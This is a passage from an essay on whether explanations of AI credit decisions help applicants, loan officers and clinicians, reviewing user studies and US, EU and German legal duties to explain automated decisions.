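Suppose the lender wants to know whether "missed payment" is enough of an explanation for applicants. It recruits people to stand in for them and gives each one a series of denied applications, along with the applicants' bank records. For each application, the participant chooses which marks to clear before reapplying. Every change costs money, because otherwise clearing everything would always be the best plan. Each participant sees only one kind of letter, because someone who had already read a fuller letter would remember it when reading a shorter one.

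| Group | What the letter contains besides the denial |
|---|---|
| No reason | Nothing |
| Filler | A paragraph about how lenders assess risk |
| Short | "Missed payment", or whichever single mark counted most |
| List | Every mark on the file |
| Rule | Every mark, and the combinations that lead to a denial |

The first group shows how well people do without help, which may be better than the lender expects. If participants can clear two marks, an applicant with all three gets the loan by clearing any pair that includes the missed payment, so guessing works two times out of three. Someone who trusts the short letter and clears only the missed payment fails every time. A true reason could therefore leave people worse off than no reason. The filler group shows whether having something to read changes what people do, regardless of its content.

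The results also depend on which cases are tested. Five of the eight possible files lead to a denial, and in four of those five, clearing the one mark in the short letter is enough to get the loan. If all files were equally common, the letter would seem to work 80% of the time, although it fails every applicant with three marks. The lender should therefore report results for each kind of file separately. It should also test wrong denials, such as those caused by mixing up two people's records, because otherwise a letter that made people accept every decision would look harmless.

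The lender would then measure:

- how many of the plans the model would approve, and what they cost
- how many mistakes in the records people report
- how well people predict the model's decisions on files they haven't seen
- how much they trust the decision and want to appeal, separately for correct and mistaken denials
- how long they take

The measures are slightly different for a loan officer who sees the model's prediction and makes the final decision. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports a loan experiment that measured accuracy, reliance on the AI, under-reliance and mental effort, and broke the results down by whether the AI was right and how confident it was.

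*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) favors judging people's reliance on an AI by whether they followed it when it was more likely than they were to be right, rather than by the outcome. The paper gives the example of two loan applications with identical contents and the same prediction, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, a loan officer who followed the AI both times was right to do so once and wrong once, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

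A pilot without explanations is an easy first step. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends one because it shows what people don't already know. The paper reanalysed an experiment in which people judged the sentiment of texts, and found that the explanations contained very little that would have improved on the participants' own judgement. Unsurprisingly, the explanations barely helped.

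Using language models as participants would be cheaper still, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can bypass the explanation. A language model that can work out the lender's decision without the letter will do well even when the letter is useless.

### Snow behind the wolf

The best early evidence for highlighting comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever a photo had snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

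They then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing which parts of each photo had influenced its prediction.

| | Before the explanations | After |
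|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

A classifier's reliance on snow is an ideal flaw for a heat map to reveal. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier's decision, and in these photos those parts contained only snow. Everyone can recognize snow and knows that it isn't part of a wolf, so viewers need no further information to conclude that the classifier is unreliable.

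But the experiment had no control group. All the students saw the same photos twice, and some might have noticed the snow on a second look without any help. They were also likely to know that classifiers pick up on backgrounds, and the questions prompted them to look for a fault.

Ribeiro and colleagues also got encouraging results from people without that training. In one experiment, crowd workers compared two versions of the newsgroup classifier. The first was more accurate on the usual test (94.0% to 88.6%) but less accurate on new websites about religion (57.3% to 69.0%). Most workers who saw explanations of both picked the second. In another experiment, workers crossed out highlighted words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. Three rounds, taking each worker under four minutes, made the classifier much more accurate on the new websites.

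All three experiments used engineering tasks, in which people judged a model from several examples and could discard or repair it. No participant had to decide whether one particular prediction was right.

### Predicting what the model will do

A person who understands a model should be able to predict its output. Hase and Bansal (2020) built two tests on this idea in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In *forward simulation*, people predict the model's output for new inputs. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict what the model will do with an altered version of that input. Our applicant does something close to the second when she wonders what would happen if she cleared the missed payment.

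The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. One model classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned over 50,000 dollars. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The model was wrong half of the time, so nobody could do well just by giving the true answer.

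LIME raised accuracy on the income model by 11.3 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. On the movie reviews it added only 1.0 point, well within the margin of error. Of the ten combinations of model and explanation method, only LIME on the income model had a significant effect. Even if no method worked, there would be roughly a one-in-eight chance of at least one result that good. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, one other method stood out. Showing the most similar known case improved predictions about altered inputs by 9.5 points.

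They also tried a fuller explanation that combined four methods. The students rated it among the best, but it raised accuracy by only 3.8 points on reviews and 0.3 on income, and neither gain was statistically significant. In general, ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped with altered inputs. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the fuller explanation might have had a moderate benefit that the experiment was too small to detect.

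A larger experiment added the controls that the husky study lacked. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their checks. Each person saw either no explanation, one of six kinds of heat map, or a dummy map, unrelated to the model, that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image. In each of three rounds, participants studied five examples and then predicted the model's output for seven new images shown without a map.

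| Task | No map | Dummy map | Best real map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 59% | 82% |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 56% | 60% |

The snow result held up. Three of the six methods clearly helped people with the huskies, and the dummy map didn't, so the gain came from what the maps showed. Three methods also helped with the leaves, which most people couldn't have told apart. No method helped with the foxes. These results are averages over the three rounds.

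Colin and colleagues blame a limit Rudin had pointed out, that a heat map shows only which parts of an image influence the model. A bright patch on a fox's ear doesn't show whether the model relies on the ear being pointed, narrow or large. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar the regions were, the less the maps helped. This is a correlation across three tasks, so it supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

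The removal tests that engineers use to measure faithfulness did not predict which maps would help people. Some of the methods with the best scores were the least useful. A lender therefore can't rely on a good score instead of testing with applicants.

### Clinicians and a biased model

People who use a model at work usually have a different task, which is to make a decision. Noticing a fault in the model matters only if it stops them from following bad advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

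The clinicians first diagnosed two patients unaided and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six patients with a model's predictions. For three patients, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three, they came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays.

| Model | Change without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
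|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the maps may have helped somewhat, but even the upper end is well short of the 11 points lost.

One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, outside the lungs. A clinician could have noticed that the highlighted areas were the wrong place to look for pneumonia, much as the students noticed the snow, but could not have told from a bright patch over a collarbone that the model was relying on age. The clinicians were also diagnosing a patient, whereas Ribeiro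 and colleagues had asked the students directly how the classifier worked.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not significant.

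### The average effect on decisions

The results of single experiments like these could be due to chance. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), the newest meta-analysis, combines 33 studies in which people did classification tasks, and covers attributions, examples and counterfactuals.

Participants performed 0.52 standard deviations better with a prediction and an explanation than with no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than with the prediction alone, so most of the benefit came from the prediction. If their scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, adding the explanation would have improved them by less than one point.

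The true effect may be even smaller than 0.09. In the studies that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, the effect was 0.05, which could easily be chance, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The effect was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences were not statistically significant.

The average covers very different tasks, and some explanations clearly did better than others. Haag also left out experiments in which people predicted the model's output, so these figures aren't evidence against the gains that Colin and colleagues found. The figures apply more to the loan officer than to the engineer, and they provide little evidence about the applicant, who isn't deciding whether to accept a prediction about someone else.

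The effect may be small partly because most participants never found out whether they had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. When people saw explanations but never learned the right answers, the team did worse than the better of the two by 0.31 standard deviations. It did better by 0.30 when people also learned the answers, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero.

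None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about the studies with feedback could explain the difference. If feedback is what matters, explanations are poorly suited to lending, because a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether a denied applicant would have repaid.

### Do fuller explanations do better?

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) compared attributions and similar displays with the same displays plus a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text explained how to read the display and what it meant in context. Across seven scenarios, including credit risk, 128 participants rated their understanding at 3.61 out of 5 without the text and 3.96 with it. Their trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

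The researchers did not check whether the participants had understood anything. The extra trust may have had little to do with understanding, because the researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to mention accuracy improvements where it could. For example, the text for a heat map of a faulty circuit board included the finding that such maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82.0% to 93.0%. This gives people a reason to trust heat maps in general but doesn't help them judge that particular map.

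The added text helped less when researchers measured decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more often, but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate or better at judging their own accuracy. People who saw only the prediction already followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Persuasive explanations also reduced how many people outperformed the AI.

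Counterfactuals show a similar gap between ratings and results. In another experiment from the medical imaging review, 118 non-experts rated counterfactual images higher than LIME and another highlighting method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But in Haag's meta-analysis, counterfactuals had no measurable effect on decisions. They may still help applicants with the different task of planning.

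### Fewer appeals

Higher trust can also change what people do about a decision. According to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, researchers in Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case in which the court had used AI. One group got no explanation, one learned how the AI worked, and one learned how it had reached its recommendation.

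On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 with an explanation. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 for people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 for those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

The press release presents this as good news, and there are reasons to agree. Courts depend on losers accepting fair rulings, and pointless appeals waste everyone's time and money. The participants also felt that an explanation showed them respect, and this feeling accounted for most of the explanation's effect on trust. Treating people with respect is worthwhile even if it doesn't help them find mistakes.

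A general account of how the AI works lowered people's wish to appeal almost as much as the specific explanation did, even though it contains nothing that would help them judge their own ruling. It would presumably do the same for people whose rulings were wrong. A successful explanation should discourage appeals against sound rulings but not against mistaken ones, and measuring that requires both kinds of ruling. The loan test includes a filler group for the same reason. If a paragraph about risk assessment makes applicants as content as "missed payment" does, their contentment is not evidence that the stated reason was useful.

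### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that so many explanations fail to improve decisions because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer with less effort than working it out.

Their model case is a maze. An AI says that there is a way through and draws the path. Finding a path may take a long time, but anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A person can therefore accept the good answers and spend their time on the rest, and the two together can do better than either alone, even if the AI is the weaker partner. (The check works in only one direction, since a bad path doesn't prove that there is no good one.)

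The words an AI highlights in a movie review can look reasonable even when its answer is wrong. For example, a review may praise the special effects at length but conclude that the film was terrible. The AI might highlight the praise and answer "positive". Sometimes an AI also gives the right answer for a bad reason, and a careful person rejects the answer.

Fok and Weld list 29 experimental results. In five, explanations helped people working with the AI do better than either people or the AI alone. All five involved mazes or factual and multiple-choice questions, where Fok and Weld judge that people could check the answer. In three others, people with explanations also did better than both, but so did people who saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. The remaining 21, most of which used lists of important inputs or highlighted words, showed no such gain. The pattern is striking, but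 Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were published.

The later evidence mostly fits Fok and Weld's claim. Heat maps don't let a clinician verify pneumonia, and they added little. The husky experiment is also consistent with the claim, which is limited to individual decisions, and Fok and Weld accept that explanations can help people debug a model. But they were too hopeful in suggesting that a highlighted spot outside the lung should make a doctor suspicious of a cancer diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues tested something very similar, and it corrected few of the diagnoses.

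Verification can't be the only way explanations help. In the reanalysis in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's ability to spot deceptive texts, which are hard to verify. That doesn't refute Fok and Weld, who require the person and the AI together to do better than either alone. But a lender would be happy with an explanation that helped without meeting that standard. The results on feedback suggest that explanations could also help people learn, over many cases, when to rely on the AI.

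Our applicant can verify whether her file is accurate and whether the lender applied its rule correctly, though nobody can verify whether she would have repaid the loan. "Missed payment" lets her check one fact, and a list of her marks lets her check all three. If she also has the rule, she can work out the denial herself and see which changes would reverse it. If Fok and Weld are right, the list should help participants in the loan test catch mistakes but not choose which marks to clear, and the rule should help with both. The test is still worth running because the combined explanation that Hase and Bansal tested also contained more information, and people liked it, but it didn't clearly help them.

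## Meeting the legal duty to explain

The lender's letter also has to satisfy the law where the applicant lives. "Missed payment" may well be enough in the United States, but it almost certainly isn't in the European Union, at least when the model makes the decision on its own.

### Principal reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a rejected applicant to the specific principal reasons for the denial. The lender can't simply say that she failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. It must give the reasons it actually used, but it doesn't have to explain how or why they counted against her. For example, the official commentary on Regulation B accepts "length of residence" as a reason, and the lender doesn't have to add that the residence was too short.

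The commentary suggests two methods for finding the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with other people's points:

1. Find the factors on which she did worst compared with the average applicant who only just passed.
2. Find the factors on which she did worst compared with the average of all applicants.

A lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

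The two methods can produce different letters. The second lender from the earlier example denies anyone whose risk score reaches 0.6. The only file that narrowly passes, with a score of 0.583, has low savings and no credit history but no missed payment.

| | $M$ | $L$ | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her points | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Average of those who just passed | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| **Gap by the first method** | **0.417** | **0** | **0** |
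| Average of all applicants | 0.208 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| **Gap by the second method** | **0.208** | **0.083** | **0.083** |

The last row is identical to her Shapley values. When a model only adds up points and the inputs vary independently, the second method and SHAP are the same calculation, so a lender with such a model has good reason to use SHAP to write its notices.

The first method gives her a better letter, though. It picks out only the missed payment, and clearing that would get her the loan. The second method also includes her savings and credit history, which never change a decision at this lender.

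At the first lender, the choice of method matters less. In the points version of its rule (two for a missed payment, one for each other mark), the applicants who just pass have one point, for either low savings or no credit history. If both groups are equally common, her gaps are 2, 0.5 and 0.5 by the first method and 1, 0.5 and 0.5 by the second. The missed payment ranks first under both methods, and the other two marks tie. Neither method determines how many of the marks count as principal reasons. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so the lender could list all three.

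The commentary also requires the lender to disclose the specific factor that led to an automatic denial, such as a bankruptcy. At the first lender, a missed payment leads to automatic denial, which supports the two-word letter. But low savings and no credit history together also lead to automatic denial, and the commentary doesn't address a second ground that would have been enough on its own. A lender that omits the second ground takes a legal risk and shortens the letter by only a few words.

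In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, took the position that a lender can't use a model if it is too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. The Bureau also warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model, and that the lender has to be able to check the approximation. In a second circular, in 2023, the Bureau added that a lender can't tick the nearest reason on the Bureau's sample form if that isn't the real one.

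Circulars like these are guidance, which the Bureau can withdraw, as it did with 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

### What the EU's Court of Justice requires

The main duty in the EU comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 gives people access to the data an organisation holds about them. If an automated decision significantly affects them, Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

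Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision included an explanation of the individual decision. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) that it did. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, because without one she could hardly use her right to contest the decision.

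The Court suggested that a company might meet the duty with a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. It ruled out just sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible.

"Missed payment" falls well short of this. It names only one of the three pieces of data the model used and doesn't explain how the model used any of them. The right of access would at least fix one earlier problem, because if the lender had mixed up her records with someone else's, she could ask for her data and find both mistakes.

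The Court's objection to formulas would not apply to the first lender's rule, since "a missed payment, or low savings with no credit history" is concise and easy to understand. A counterfactual is riskier because the Court did not specify how many variations a company has to describe, and a lender that described only one would leave out either her savings or her credit history.

If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The Court also held that a country can't have a rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

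### SCHUFA wins and has to explain more

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had to apply these principles to SCHUFA, the country's largest credit reference agency. SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. It gives its business customers a score that estimates how likely a person is to pay, which often affects whether that person gets a loan, a phone contract or a flat.

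*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the lead case, I ZR 227/25. In October 2023, a man received a letter from SCHUFA with a table of all the scores it had sent out about him in the previous twelve months. For each score, the table gave the probability that he would meet his obligations and a rating, in plus and minus signs, for each type of data, including past payment problems, recent credit activity and the length of his credit history.

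This was far more information than the loan applicant got, and it even showed whether inputs raised or lowered the result, but it was still hard to understand. The probabilities sent to one bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, with no explanation for the difference.

He sued, and the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that influenced his score most and to explain how meaningful the score was. It did not order SCHUFA to disclose the algorithm. SCHUFA appealed in this case and three similar ones. On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court set aside the parts of all four Dresden judgments that had gone against SCHUFA and sent the cases back for a new hearing (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*).

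The Dresden court was wrong to treat as irrelevant whether a score had actually affected the claimants. It was also wrong to use terms too vague to enforce, such as the criteria with the "strongest" influence. The claimants can now reword their requests, but they have not yet won an explanation.

The Federal Court's reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. If a company relied mainly on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract, SCHUFA must do more than list data types with plus and minus signs. It must explain the criteria behind each rating and how it weighs the types of data against each other. It must also explain obvious inconsistencies, such as widely differing scores. Like the Court of Justice, the Federal Court doesn't require a complex formula or a description of every calculation.

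SCHUFA had also argued that such explanations would reveal a business secret. The Federal Court rejected this as a general defence because even a genuine secret has no absolute protection. This is a large change for credit scoring in Germany. Blasek (2025) notes that in 2014, under an older data protection law, the same court treated the formula, the weights and the choice of comparison groups as secrets that outweighed a person's interest in transparency.

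### Proving that the score mattered

Several German appeal courts had required rejected customers to prove that a score was decisive, even though customers can't see how the bank used it. The OLG Nürnberg (2025), for example, held that SCHUFA didn't have to help customers prove this, because SCHUFA couldn't see how the bank used the score either. That is a reasonable point about SCHUFA, but customers could rarely prove anything, because the bank, which did know, wasn't a party to the case.

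The Federal Court disagreed with the Nuremberg appeal court and five others. Under its rulings, the customer has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or one connected to it, made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. A court then presumes that the score was the main cause of the decision unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that.

Critics nevertheless see the rulings as a step backwards. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people can find out how SCHUFA weighs their data only after they have lost a loan or a flat. In her view, the right should let citizens question such systems in advance, but the rulings reduce it to a way of limiting damage afterwards.

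The rulings do have this effect, and it looks particularly odd for SCHUFA's "base score", which was 20.22% in the lead case. SCHUFA says it never sends this score to companies and calculates it only to inform the person concerned. If the Dresden court finds this is true, the base score doesn't significantly affect anyone in the legal sense, and SCHUFA doesn't have to explain the one score it produces for the people it rates.

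However, the right to see one's own data doesn't depend on harm, so people can still look for errors before they apply. The rulings concern letters from 2023 and a scoring method that SCHUFA began to replace on 17 March 2026. Hubrig doubts that the new twelve-criterion score is as transparent as SCHUFA advertises. She notes that a new provision on scoring in Germany's data protection act takes effect on 20 November 2026, but argues that the rulings will still shape how courts treat other scoring systems.

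Delay is a problem even for people with a good case. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes a plaintiff who complained to the data protection authority in October 2018. The authority refused to act in June 2020, and the plaintiff went to the administrative court a month later. An explanation that arrives after years of litigation is of little use to someone who needs a loan now, so the contents of the first letter matter a great deal.

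### Weights without a cut-off

Suppose the two lenders in the example had to explain how they weigh their inputs. The first would report weights of 2, 1 and 1, and the second weights in the ratio 5 to 2 to 2. The lists look similar, but the lenders would treat the applicant differently once she cleared the missed payment.

To tell the lenders apart, she also needs their cut-offs. A credit agency may not be able to give her them, because the company that receives the score can set its own. She could get a full explanation of her score and still not know what would have changed the decision.

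Weights also describe some models poorly. The first lender's rule fits a points system, but many rules don't. In the café example, neither drink has a single weight, because each drink's effect depends on the temperature. A court that demands weights for such a model will get averages, which can be as misleading as the attributions discussed earlier.

### The Consumer Credit Directive and Article 86

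From 20 November 2026, EU lenders must also follow national rules based on the new Consumer Credit Directive. Member states had to adopt these rules by 20 November 2025, but the German parliament was still working on its bill in April 2026, when a Bundestag committee published *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026).

Under Article 18 of the directive, a consumer can ask for human intervention if the credit check involves automated processing of personal data. She can get a clear and comprehensible explanation of the check, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the result.

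This right is easier to use than the one in the GDPR because the processing need only be involved in the credit check. A lender can't avoid it by having a loan officer sign off on the model's output, and the applicant doesn't have to prove the score was decisive. "Missed payment" wouldn't meet this standard either, since it explains neither the logic of the check nor how the other two inputs affected it.

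Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A person may make the final decision, as long as they base it on the system's output. (The Act's definition of AI leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people, so the loan model would count only if the lender had trained it on data.)

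The date when Article 86 starts to apply is less clear. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for this type of high-risk system to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so an applicant could argue that it already applies. A lender could reply that Article 86 depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which belong with the postponed duties.

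The answer may not matter much to a loan applicant, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It would matter more to a job applicant whom a manager rejects based on a model's ranking, because the GDPR's right to an explanation may not cover that decision and the Consumer Credit Directive doesn't.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the organisation must explain | Is "missed payment" enough? |
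|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | A credit denial | The specific principal reasons | Perhaps |
| GDPR, Article 15 | An automated decision with a significant effect | Which data it used and how | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive | A credit check involving automated processing | The logic, risks and effect of the check | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably not |

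The GDPR row may change because the European Commission proposed substantial amendments to the rules on automated decisions in November 2025. According to PPC Land, the amendments still need legislative approval and could take years to take effect.

### Can technical explanations meet these duties?

There is a fair case that showing only the influential inputs can meet the legal duty to explain. None of these laws requires a complete account of the model, and the Court of Justice objects to explanations that are too long. For a model that only adds up points, SHAP matches one of the two American methods, and counterfactual methods do what the Court suggested. A lender can produce either kind of explanation automatically for every applicant.

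The law requires an account of what the organisation actually did. The applicant's Shapley values can't provide one because they are the same at both lenders, and a single counterfactual shows only one way to get a different result.

So whether a method can meet the duty depends on the model. If the second lender sends her its points and its cut-off, it has told her everything it did. Shapley values from the first lender wouldn't tell her everything, but that lender could send her the two minimal sufficient sets instead. A lender should check whether its model's inputs interact before choosing a method, and most explanation software doesn't run this check.

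Some models may have no explanation that is both accurate and short. The rule that denies anyone with at least ten of twenty marks fits in a sentence despite its huge number of minimal sufficient sets, but a large neural network may have just as many and be impossible to describe so briefly. Under the American regulator's 2022 position, a lender couldn't use such a model. The Court of Justice has not prohibited such models, but its requirements also contain no exemption for an organisation that can't explain its procedure intelligibly.

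The organisation also chooses the explanation, and it may later have to defend the decision in court. Barocas and colleagues were already worried about this power over disclosure, and the laws do little to limit it. Regulation B accepts two methods that can produce different explanations, and the European rules don't prescribe a method. A person who receives only the explanation cannot check it.

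Explanation Cards, which attach tested limits to an explanation, would help with part of this. With a card from the first lender, the applicant would know not to rely on the missed payment's attribution. But she still wouldn't have the rule, and a page of plots is hard to reconcile with a duty to be concise and intelligible. The cards seem better suited to a data protection authority or a court-appointed expert, who has the time and training to read them. The procedure for trade secrets lets an authority or court examine the protected material. It could check the explanation against the model at the same time, which the applicant can't do.

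### A letter that would do

The first lender doesn't need any of this machinery. It could write:

> We denied your application because of a missed payment, which is enough for a denial by itself. Low savings and no credit history together are also enough. We would have approved your application without the missed payment and with either higher savings or a credit history.

This explanation gives all three reasons, and the American commentary describes up to four as useful. It explains how the lender used them, as the Court of Justice requires. In the EU, the lender should also tell her how to get a copy of her data and how to ask a person to review the decision.

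The letter still doesn't explain why a missed payment *should* count against her, or whether it really predicts that she won't repay. She may have no right to know, since Germany's Federal Court held that the GDPR doesn't entitle people to an explanation of how meaningful a score is. The court reasoned that the right of access doesn't cover the scientific soundness of a scoring model.
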